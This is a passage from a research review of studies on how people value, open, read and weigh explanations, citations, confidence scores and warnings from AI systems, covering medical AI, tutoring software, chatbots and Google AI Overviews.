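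That looks like the reverse of what the juries decided. Much of the disagreement comes from the performance levels in the Danish survey, where even the worst system was as good as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues assumed that no hospital would introduce a worse one, and they acknowledge that including it would probably have changed how much weight performance received. An importance percentage depends on the range of levels the researchers picked as well as on what people care about.

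Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, tested a wider range of AI performance. They asked 3,000 Americans to imagine having a rash examined by an AI that ranged from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 32.5 percentage points, the largest effect in the survey. Matching a general practitioner accounted for 19.1 of those points. The further improvement to better than a specialist added 13.4, less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician present. The survey didn't include explanation as an attribute, so its importance can't be ranked against the others. The results do suggest that patients mainly want to avoid a bad AI and care less about how far a good one surpasses doctors.

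Later surveys that compare only good levels of AI performance agree with the Danish one. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Danish survey with 596 people in Singapore. Explanation had almost the same weight as before, 27.7%, although the weight of the doctor's responsibility fell to 31.5%. The quality of the AI's suggestions had a weight of about 9%. *Patients' and dermatologists' preferences in artificial intelligence–driven skin cancer diagnostics* (Haggenmüller, Maron and colleagues, 2024) was a conjoint survey in which patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%, according to the review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026). The gap between explainability and accuracy was wider among patients who had used AI before.

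Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, gave a similar choice to patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of the 12,563 who answered, 70.2% preferred an AI with high accuracy and a comprehensible decision path to a more accurate one that they could not follow. The share was about 80% in North and South America and 63% in Asia. The question didn't specify how much accuracy patients would give up for the explanation, so those who thought "high" was good enough may have felt they were giving up nothing important.

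Most of these results make sense if people first want a system to be accurate enough, and will then give up extra accuracy for an explanation. They are less willing to do so when the explained system might be worse than a person. The juries are a partial exception, since most jurors also rejected a partly explained system that matched human experts. Their votes suggest that some of the demand for medical explanations fades when people think through a particular case.

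All these surveys concern predictions and diagnoses, where the most accurate models have often been the hardest to explain. Nussberger and colleagues note that this trade-off between accuracy and explainability isn't inevitable. It may not apply to chatbots that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the model uses that text to reach the answer. For users, the main drawback of reading a summary of that reasoning is the time it takes.

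### Surprise as a reason to ask

Conjoint weights average over imagined decisions, but how much people want an explanation varies from one output to the next. Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021), in *Cases for Explainable Software Systems*, start from the principle that people need an explanation when a system doesn't behave as they expected. In interviews, the Vancouver participants likewise said they mostly wanted reasons when the AI contradicted them.

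In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with a fake dating site. According to *To explain or not?*, Penn State's account of the experiment, 227 single Americans answered questions about themselves and read that the site normally found five "top picks" for each user. The site then gave each participant five, two or ten picks, with a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a brief one or none.

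Detailed explanations increased people's trust and sense of understanding when the site gave more or fewer picks than promised. When it gave the promised five, brief explanations worked better. In Penn State's account, however, a simple explanation was enough for people who got ten picks. The experiment had nine versions of the site with about 25 people in each, which is too small to settle such details. In both accounts, people who got too few picks responded best to a detailed explanation.

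Trust and a feeling of understanding also differ from demand, since people can appreciate an explanation they would never have asked for. The researchers had decided how many picks each person would see, so no account of a matching algorithm could have given the true reason for the number, yet the explanations still increased trust. Surprise therefore seems to make people more receptive to explanations in general, including ones that don't deserve their trust.

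This could be harmful when the surprise signals a mistake. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to judge six job applicants from their CVs, with the help of an AI's ratings. For three of the applicants, the AI's rating was 40% too low. Participants trusted the AI less on these applicants, and their sense that its output had violated their expectations accounted for the whole drop in trust and part of their tendency to depart from the AI's rating. Participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong ratings, although the researchers had hoped that explanations would sharpen the sense that something was wrong.

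### Everyday use and differences between users

Two studies from Georgia Tech looked at ordinary uses of AI, where less is at stake than in a hospital. *"Good" XAI Design* examined the properties that researchers recommend for explanations. The 87 end users in the study valued comprehensibility most. Contrastive explanations, which say why the system gave one answer instead of another (cow parsley instead of hemlock, for example), may have had a negative effect overall, although researchers often advocate them. This may be because mentioning the alternative raises a doubt the user didn't have before. That would be annoying in a music app but could be very useful to the walker. The study is too small and early-stage to distinguish helpful doubts from pointless ones.

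*Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective* found that people don't naturally accept explanations in daily life. Those who looked for one wanted it to fit their situation and help them adapt to the system. The paper treats going without explanations as a legitimate choice that designers should support, and it discusses other ways to help people deal with an AI's ambiguity. This fits with interviews in which people said they had no use for reasons when the answer already looked right.

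An explanation may also feel like pressure. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made decisions with advice from an AI. Those who received detailed reasons felt slightly less autonomous than those who received brief advice (3.73 versus 3.84, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). The effect reversed among students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity. Because the average difference is small, it probably matters less than the reader's personality.

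Knowledge of AI changes how people interpret an explanation, though it doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups watched three robots cross dangerous terrain to bring food to stranded space explorers. The robots made the same moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons in words, another described its moves without giving reasons, and the third showed the numbers that determined its choices.

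The numbers were scores for how good each possible action was. They showed which action the robot would pick, but not what made it better, such as a boulder rolling in from the left. Both groups trusted the numbers too much, though for different reasons, and people with a background in AI were more prone to this. Both groups also read meanings into the explanations that the researchers hadn't intended. Some Merlin users had asked for clearer numbers, but Ehsan and colleagues' result suggests that people who feel able to interpret a score may be more likely to read too much into it. The result is also a problem for developers who test explanations on themselves, because their reactions are a poor guide to those of end users.

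### Valuing an explanation without reading it

In some surveys, about 70% of patients choose an explainable AI, but people also ignore explanations in daily life. These findings are compatible if people value explanations partly as a safeguard, just as someone can want the right to appeal a court's decision and hope never to use it. An explanation that a patient never opens may still protect them if their doctor reads it, or if it is available when something goes wrong.

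Several results support this reading. In the Danish and Singaporean surveys, respondents gave more weight to a doctor's responsibility for the decision than to any other attribute, and that responsibility does not give the patient an explanation to read. Almost three quarters of the hospital patients who answered Busch and colleagues' question about diagnosis wanted doctors and AI to work together, with the doctor making the final decision. In the skin cancer survey, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither the clinician nor the patient could trace how it reached its decision. Given that wording, some of these patients may be satisfied as long as their doctor can trace it.

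The American respondents also valued checks by institutions. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group, each raised the chance of choosing a visit by 11.1 percentage points. Learning that developers had trained the AI on data representative of the US population added 11.9 points compared with hearing nothing about the data.

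However, respondents who read that the training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people were no less likely to choose the AI than when they read nothing about its data. They may have assumed the data was biased when they had no information, or many may not have seen why the imbalance would affect a diagnosis. If the second explanation is right, publishing a description of the training data won't protect patients unless someone who understands how the imbalance affects diagnoses also reads it.

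The safeguard interpretation is still an inference, because explainability was a single attribute in the Danish and Singaporean surveys. "As explainable as a doctor's decision" could mean that the patient receives an explanation, that the doctor can give one if asked, or that an investigator could obtain one after a mistake. A conjoint survey could separate these attributes and measure how much each contributes to the 27%. If respondents mostly value an investigator's ability to obtain an explanation, a hospital could meet much of the demand without showing patients any explanations.

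## Observed behaviour: whether people open, read or ask for explanations

If people value an explanation partly as a safeguard, many will leave it unopened. Surveys can't show how many, but software can record what people click, and an eye-tracker can follow their gaze on the screen to show whether they look at what they have opened.

### Explained hints in tutoring software

Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, studied a program that teaches university students an algorithm for solving puzzles in which each choice limits the others. The program compares how each student uses its tools with how 110 earlier students used them. If the student works like those who learned little, it gives a hint, such as to use the reset button less. A button under the hint, labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?", leads to six pages explaining how the program classified the student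 and chose the hint.

The researchers showed students how to open the explanation pages and told them that doing so was optional. Of the 30 students who received at least one hint, 24 opened an explanation. On average, these 24 opened explanations for three-quarters of their hints and looked at the pages for 38.5 seconds per hint, though individual averages ranged from under a second to 140 seconds. The two pages on why the student had received the hint and why the program expected them to learn little accounted for about two-thirds of page views. Nobody opened the page on how the program calculated a hint's rank, and only one student used the button for requesting more detail.

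The students were paid volunteers who had just seen a demonstration of the button, so people using such a program on their own would probably open fewer explanations. Of the six students who never opened one, three thought the hint was clear enough and three hadn't wanted the hint.

Students who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, looked at the explanations for longer. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, therefore recruited only students who scored low on this trait and on conscientiousness. Of the 16 who were given the same button as before, seven opened an explanation and only three went beyond the first page. Because the researchers chose students they expected to skip explanations, these figures are a poor estimate for students in general.

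Of the other nine students, who never looked, four said they saw no need for an explanation and two said they wanted to concentrate on the problem. The remaining three said they hadn't noticed the button, so their not looking isn't evidence of what they wanted.

For another 20 students with the same traits, the first page opened automatically beside each hint. If they tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading. Fourteen of the 20 opened more pages.

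| | Button, mixed students (2021) | Button, low-scoring students (2024) | First page opens automatically, low-scoring students (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who received hints | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| Chose to open an explanation | 24 | 7 | Not applicable |
| Went beyond the first page | Not given | 3 | 14 |
| Average time looking, per hint | 38.5 seconds (the 24 openers only) | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |

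The difference between 6.6 and 34.1 seconds is less reliable than it appears, because Bahel and colleagues removed two outliers from the button group before averaging. Their other figures suggest that these were two students who looked at the later pages for 171 and 227 seconds per hint. Including them would raise the group's average to roughly 30 seconds. The number of students who went beyond the first page is better evidence that automatic display made a difference. It was 14 of 20 with automatic display and 3 of 16 with the button.

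The effect on attention faded. When the page first appeared, all but one student looked at it for at least five seconds, and some for about 40. From the fourth appearance onwards, they looked at it for 0.8 to 5 seconds. Parts of the text were the same each time, so students had less to gain from reading it again. The message had little effect, as seven of the ten students who saw it closed the page anyway. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation.

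Students who saw the page automatically also learned more. Between tests before and after the session, they made 70% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% in the button group. This suggests that students can skip explanations that would have helped them. But the difference is surprisingly large for about half a minute of reading per hint, the groups were small, and the two students in the button group who read the most learned very little. In the 2021 study, students who opened explanations learned about as much as students whose hints came without any. The pages also explained why the program gave its hints, rather than the algorithm the students were studying. If the pages helped, it may have been because they persuaded less conscientious students to follow the hints, as Conati and colleagues suggest.

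### Explanations beside a suggested decision

People may not read an explanation even when it appears on the screen without a click. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people recruited online read 15 records of university students and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out. They first made their own choice, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was right about 73% of the time. Three groups also saw which facts in the record had counted most towards the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text depending on the group. A fourth group saw no explanation.

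The researchers had planned to compare these formats and assumed that people would read the explanations. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on them, including the time they took to read the suggestion and click their final answer.

In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers later decided they had hidden it too well. It was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so the result shows that few people read closely when they had the least reason to.

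Participants spent longer on their final choice when the AI disagreed with their first one. When it agreed, they took 54% as long and changed their answer in 0.68% of cases. The Vancouver interviewees had described the same habit, which makes it hard to catch mistakes that the person and the AI share.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. The explanations may not be the reason, because these figures include the group that saw no explanations, and people may feel less sure of a first choice that is wrong.

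Participants spent about four times as long on the final choice with a text explanation as with none, and were more likely to switch. Those with no experience of AI who saw the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The text seems to have persuaded them without helping them judge the suggestion. Spillner and colleagues had not planned these analyses and some subgroups are small, so the exact figures matter less than the small difference between them.

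Skimming didn't obviously make people less accurate. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably spent longer on the cases they found hard, so the comparison doesn't show that reading made them less accurate. The figures suggest that a glance was often enough to match the AI's accuracy, but not to catch its mistakes.

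### What people ask chatbots

Chatbot users can ask for a reason in their own words, without finding a button. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly from several chatbots, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to have recorded.

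The analysis focuses on the 368,644 exchanges in which the chatbot made a claim or recommendation that someone could check and the user's reply engaged with it. If a chatbot tells a user that a plant is cow parsley, "How do you know?" counts as checking, and "But the stem has purple blotches" counts as challenging. "Does it grow in shade?" counts as accepting, because the user moves on without questioning the answer. Users checked or challenged the chatbot in 28.7% of these exchanges.

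Only some of those replies were requests for an explanation. Challenges dispute the answer, and some checks, such as "Are you sure?", ask for confirmation rather than reasons. After a user accepted an answer, the next message was a check 8.2% of the time and a challenge 10.1% of the time. The records don't show whether users also clicked a link or searched elsewhere. The 28.7% therefore measures visible doubt, not how often people verify answers or ask for explanations.

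Software detected phrases that invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the chatbots' answers, but only 1.33% of answers contained a web address. A person reviewed about 20 of the detected phrases and found that only two-thirds invoked an authority, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% probably understates how often users had a source they could open, because the saved conversations leave out some of the source panels that chatbots display. Even so, answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address.

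People checked and challenged answers more often when the answers included a web address. The links may have helped people find mistakes, or chatbots may provide links on subjects where people already have doubts. The records don't show which explanation is correct.

In ShareChat, users were more likely to check or challenge an answer if the record included a reasoning trace. In WildChat, they were slightly less likely to challenge an answer with a trace, and about as likely to check it as an answer without one. The two collections cover different models and users, and a trace in the record doesn't mean that the user saw or read it.

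In ShareChat conversations with ChatGPT, users questioned 37.6% of answers from models identified as reasoning models and 32.5% of answers from other models. The difference remained after Biswas and Lin controlled for the topic and other features of the conversation. But people may take harder problems to reasoning models, and those models' answers also expressed uncertainty more often (46.7% against 37.1%), so the result doesn't show that reading a trace makes people more critical.

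How often users questioned the chatbot also depended on the task. Biswas and Lin picked out the tenth of longer conversations in which users questioned the chatbot most. These made up 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that a program that fails to run immediately gives the user grounds to question the advice, while a merely adequate paragraph does not. In technical conversations, users were also slightly more likely to check an uncertain answer than a confident one, and less likely to challenge it. Uncertain answers may lead people to investigate instead of arguing.

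All these figures depend on labels assigned by a language model. One person reviewed 650 of them and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. The review can't show what share of all checks the model missed, and without a second reviewer, we don't know whether other people would assign the same labels. The 28.7% also leaves out everyone who read an answer and didn't reply.

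### Clicks on cited sources

Search records can show whether people open cited sources, which chat transcripts leave out. Many Google results pages include an AI Overview, a summary with links to sources. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let software record their browsing in March 2025. Google produced a summary for 18% of their searches, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

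People also clicked on the ordinary results less often when the page had a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data further in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the differences remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits.

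The 1% figure is somewhat uncertain because the researchers counted clicks only on the first three sources in each summary, and they collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, when Google may have shown different ones. But people would have had to click on the remaining sources many times as often as on the first three for such clicks to be common.

Searches that trigger a summary may be ones that need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with an experiment in January and February 2026. More than 1,000 Americans installed a browser extension, which hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for those who could not. Both groups searched equally often and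 were equally satisfied with their searches.

The experiment counted visits to ordinary results, which people may open to find an answer as well as to check one. People opened more pages when there was no summary, presumably because they needed them to find the answer. They seldom used those pages to check the summary when there was one. People were equally satisfied either way, which suggests that those who saw the summary didn't miss the extra pages, but doesn't show whether they got correct information.

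Opening the sources would sometimes have revealed unsupported claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) divided summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of them. Some of those claims may still be true, but readers who open sources only when a claim sounds wrong will miss any unsupported claims that seem plausible.

People use sources somewhat more when their task is to judge an answer, though still not much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Hovering can show where a claim comes from, but rarely whether the source supports it. Most satisfaction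 ratings were above 4 out of 5.

The researchers think students relied on how plausible an answer sounded. That fits the results, but one question asked why leaves change colour in autumn, and some students may already have known the answer. With only 12 participants, the study can't separate misplaced trust from existing knowledge.

### Two readings of low use

People seem to want an explanation when they have a reason to doubt the answer. Spillner and colleagues' participants took nearly twice as long when the AI disagreed with them, and chatbot users asked more questions about technical problems than about writing. A general lack of interest can't explain why use changes so much with the circumstances. Still, some low use clearly occurs because people don't want an explanation, at least at that moment. Students said that a hint was clear or that they didn't need an explanation.

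The other interpretation is that explanations take too much time or answer the wrong question. The tutoring experiment supports the first possibility, since many more students explored the explanations when the first page opened automatically. But removing the click isn't enough, since people in the dropout study skimmed explanations that were already on the screen. Reading also takes effort, which may not seem worthwhile to someone who expects to learn nothing new.

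There is less direct evidence on whether people ignore explanations because they answer the wrong questions. Before building their explanations, Conati and colleagues gave nine students a button to say what they wanted to know about each hint. The students used it for 51% of hints, although they knew that the researchers wanted feedback. In 48% of their responses they asked why the program had given the hint, in 32% they asked how it had chosen the hint, and in 14% they wanted no explanation. The finished program answered both questions, so a mismatch with these requests is unlikely to be why some students ignored its explanations.

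The dropout study is a more likely example. Its explanations showed which facts had counted most towards the AI's suggestion, but participants had already seen those facts in the student's record. They needed to know whether the AI had weighed the facts sensibly, and a list of weights doesn't show that to someone who doesn't know what the right weights are.

In *ConvXAI* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), thirteen people used an AI that commented on the abstracts of scientific papers. In one version, they could ask a chatbot their own questions about the comments, including how to change a sentence to get a different verdict. In the other, they opened explanations from a collapsible panel. Most found the chatbot more useful for understanding the comments and improving their writing.

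This suggests that people get more from explanations when they can ask for what they need, including instructions on what to do next. But the chatbot also suggested follow-up questions and kept track of the conversation, so participants may have preferred it as much for convenience as for better answers. They were judging its usefulness in a study of explanations, so we can't tell from the results how often they would ask for one in their ordinary work.

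## Experiments on how users weigh explanations against other information

A chatbot can give reasons, links and an expression of doubt along with its answer, and the reader may already know something about the subject. To find out which of these changes people's minds, researchers keep the answer the same and add or remove one piece of information at a time.

### Reasons and sources beside the same answer

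Kim, who led the Merlin interviews, later studied chatbots with Vaughan and other colleagues. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), they first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Participants treated contradictions in a reply as a reason to doubt it, and they looked for sources to check its details.

The team then gave 308 American adults eight difficult trivia questions, each with two possible answers. An invented AI called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came alone, some with a paragraph of reasons, some with three links and some with both. The reasons supported the answer but didn't necessarily reflect how the model had reached it. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

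| What came with the answer | Participants accepted it when right | Participants accepted it when wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first row looks odd because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. Reasons made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

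Participants found the reasons equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong, rating the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With sources alone, the ratings were 4.45 and 3.90. Reasons also made participants less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, they said they would ask one after 65.3% of bare answers but only 27.6% of answers with reasons.

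It is less clear how the sources helped, since participants opened one in only about a quarter of cases. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the correct answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. Another 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources, but users can't do this in a product that puts links beside every answer.

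The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *p* of cases, and people accept a share *r* of its right answers and *w* of its wrong ones, their own accuracy on two-way questions is

$$p\,r + (1-p)(1-w).$$

With the rates in the table, sources alone give the best result when *p* is below about 57%, and reasons with sources do better above that. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 74% with both and 69% with sources alone. These figures are only illustrative, since people would probably treat a better AI differently, but they show how reasons can increase overreliance and still raise accuracy. A good AI is right most of the time, so accepting more of its answers usually helps.

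Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, it answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this. Participants accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in the AI's text, so the comparison is between different questions. These contradictions also gave readers enough information to work out the right answer, which many contradictions wouldn't do.

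### Citations that don't support the answer

In the think-aloud sessions, one participant took a citation to imply that the answer had come from the cited page, which isn't always true. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write each answer first, then searched the web for pages to cite. The 303 participants asked their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were pages found for another person's question.

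Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did, and random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, and they did so for about a tenth of the answers with citations. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people who saw no citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). They may have realized from the address that the citation was irrelevant, but they may also have checked answers they already doubted.

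Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that references raised trust and willingness to share an AI-written answer by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. They showed Google's AI-written summaries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, to 4,927 people representative of American adults. The invalid links included invented references and broken links. Perhaps the two experiments disagree because an invented reference on the right subject looks normal until someone tries to open it, whereas a page about something else may look wrong from its address.

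Participants in the same experiment also trusted answers more when a label said that most users had found them helpful, and less when it said that few had. Li and Aral had chosen the percentages on the labels at random. Like the references, the labels affected trust but contained no real evidence about the answers.

Irrelevant citations can also win votes when people compare two complete answers. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's preferences between answers from chatbots that search the web. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as citations that supported their claims (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in its statistical model). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

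Researchers seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers about scientific literature, found that they clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 of these votes. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of comparisons, experts also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

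These effects are small, and the two groups judged different kinds of answers. Still, a researcher may know the cited papers well enough to see that one doesn't belong, while an end user asking about an unfamiliar subject has to open the source to find out.

### When sources seem beside the point

Whether people care about sources also seems to depend on the question. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, studied answers from systems that retrieve documents and base their replies on them. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one better supported than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pair with an explanation and judged again. The explanation listed supporting passages, linked individual statements to passages, or described how much of the topic the answer covered.

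Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing an explanation and in 165 afterwards. However, the explanations for some of the weaker answers bluntly stated that the answer had no traceable origin or that no verifiable references supported it. The result therefore shows mainly that people heed accurate warnings, and a company might be reluctant to put such warnings beside its own product's answers.

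In their comments, workers often cited sources as the deciding factor on factual questions but tended to dismiss them on subjective ones. This makes sense, because a source can show that somebody holds an opinion but not that the user should share it. The evidence for this difference is thin, though, because it comes from free-text comments, which Łajewska and Balog call preliminary, and six of the 21 workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

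### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes less time to read than a source, and users often ask for one. For *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, then chose between their own and the AI's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar people. Some had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it.

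Showing participants the AI's confidence scores led them to rely on it more when its confidence was above 80%, even if they couldn't see its prediction. Without the scores, they relied on it about equally often whether it was confident or not. The scores therefore improved trust calibration, but they did not make the final predictions more accurate.

To see why, let $w_c$ be the share of cases in which the AI's confidence is *c*, and let $h_c$ be the person's own accuracy on those cases. If the scores are correct, the AI is right in a share *c* of them. The most a person can gain over always following the AI, if they use the score alone to decide whom to follow, is

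$$G = \sum_c w_c \max(0,\; h_c - c).$$

Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so *G* was zero. When the confidence score was low, they had good reason to doubt the AI but no better answer of their own. Similarly, a low score beside "cow parsley" helps a walker who knows how to check the stem more than one who knows nothing about plants, unless the second walker leaves the plant alone.

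In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a bar chart showing how much each fact contributed to the prediction. They hoped people would notice when no fact stood out and become more cautious. Participants relied on the AI about equally at all levels of its confidence, as they had with no explanation. But only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

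A single uncertainty score for a chatbot's answer doesn't show which of the answer's claims are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, therefore compared scores for the whole answer, each step of the argument and each word. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

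None of the scores made people more accurate. Participants who saw no scores were right 65.7% of the time and the other groups 61.7% to 64.8%, but these differences were too small to be reliable. Shading uncertain words in red even raised agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, yet they searched the web for fewer questions (24.7% compared with 34.2%) and followed fewer links.

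Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step scores were clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But people's judgements were no better, so the display may just have made outside checks feel unnecessary. The scores may also have been poor, since language models are often confident when they are wrong. The three versions also differed in appearance and in the method used to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not have caused the differences in results.

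Signs of uncertainty can also lower overall trust. Li and Aral marked uncertain passages in orange, and in some answers they also marked confident passages in green. People trusted the answers less in both cases. Nobody saw green alone, so this doesn't show how people react to an answer marked as certain throughout. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result for hedged wording, which reduced how many answers people accepted without making people more accurate. It also cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that the accuracy people had observed in an AI affected whether they accepted its answers more than its stated confidence did.

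An AI's stated certainty may affect people's confidence in their decisions more than its explanations do. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of an AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and no explanation. The type of explanation made no clear difference to participants' confidence, but they were about a quarter of a point more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

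### Warnings about known failures

Developers can also tell users which kinds of cases a system gets wrong, as the pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study had asked. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings in three experiments with 225 people in total. The tasks were detecting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite photos and identifying birds. In each experiment, one group worked alone, one saw answers from a simulated AI, and one saw those answers along with warnings on ten of the thirty cases. Participants might read, for example, that the AI was right only 20% of the time on cases of that type.

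On reviews and birds, people with the AI and warnings were more accurate than people working alone. They were not more accurate on satellite photos, where people working alone were right about 90% of the time. On birds, they also did better than the AI by itself. But overall, they were not reliably more accurate than people who had the AI without warnings. With about 25 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a real difference, but they don't establish that the warnings caused the overall improvement.

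The best evidence that the warnings helped comes from two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, but those who also saw the warnings did not, presumably because they could tell the species apart once they knew to look. A similar warning about two species of wren made no clear difference.

Warnings didn't help with the reviews the AI tended to get wrong either. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know how to use this information. There were only two possible answers, so when the AI was right 20% of the time, participants could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Few seem to have worked this out. Telling them "This review is probably the opposite of what the AI says" might have been more useful than giving the percentage. The pathologists in the earlier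 interviews also struggled to use accuracy figures until the researchers turned the figures into advice.

Confidence scores and warnings work best when the user can do better than the AI on the doubtful cases. Warnings have the advantage of identifying a kind of case that users can learn to recognise, but developers have to discover the weakness first. Neither the warnings nor the improvement on woodpeckers changed how much participants said they trusted the AI. Citations, by contrast, could raise trust even when they were useless.

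### Knowledge that the AI lacks

Users sometimes know something that the AI doesn't. In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues told half the groups that the AI didn't know whether the person in the census record was married. This made no clear difference to how much participants relied on the AI, which was reasonable because the AI was nearly as accurate without that fact (83% compared with 84%).

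Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested a case where the missing fact mattered much more. They asked 752 people to decide whether an employer would have hired certain candidates. In the first twenty rounds, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. In the next twenty, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the outcome. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. With all three ratings, people could do better than the AI.

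Participants decided on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw several paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
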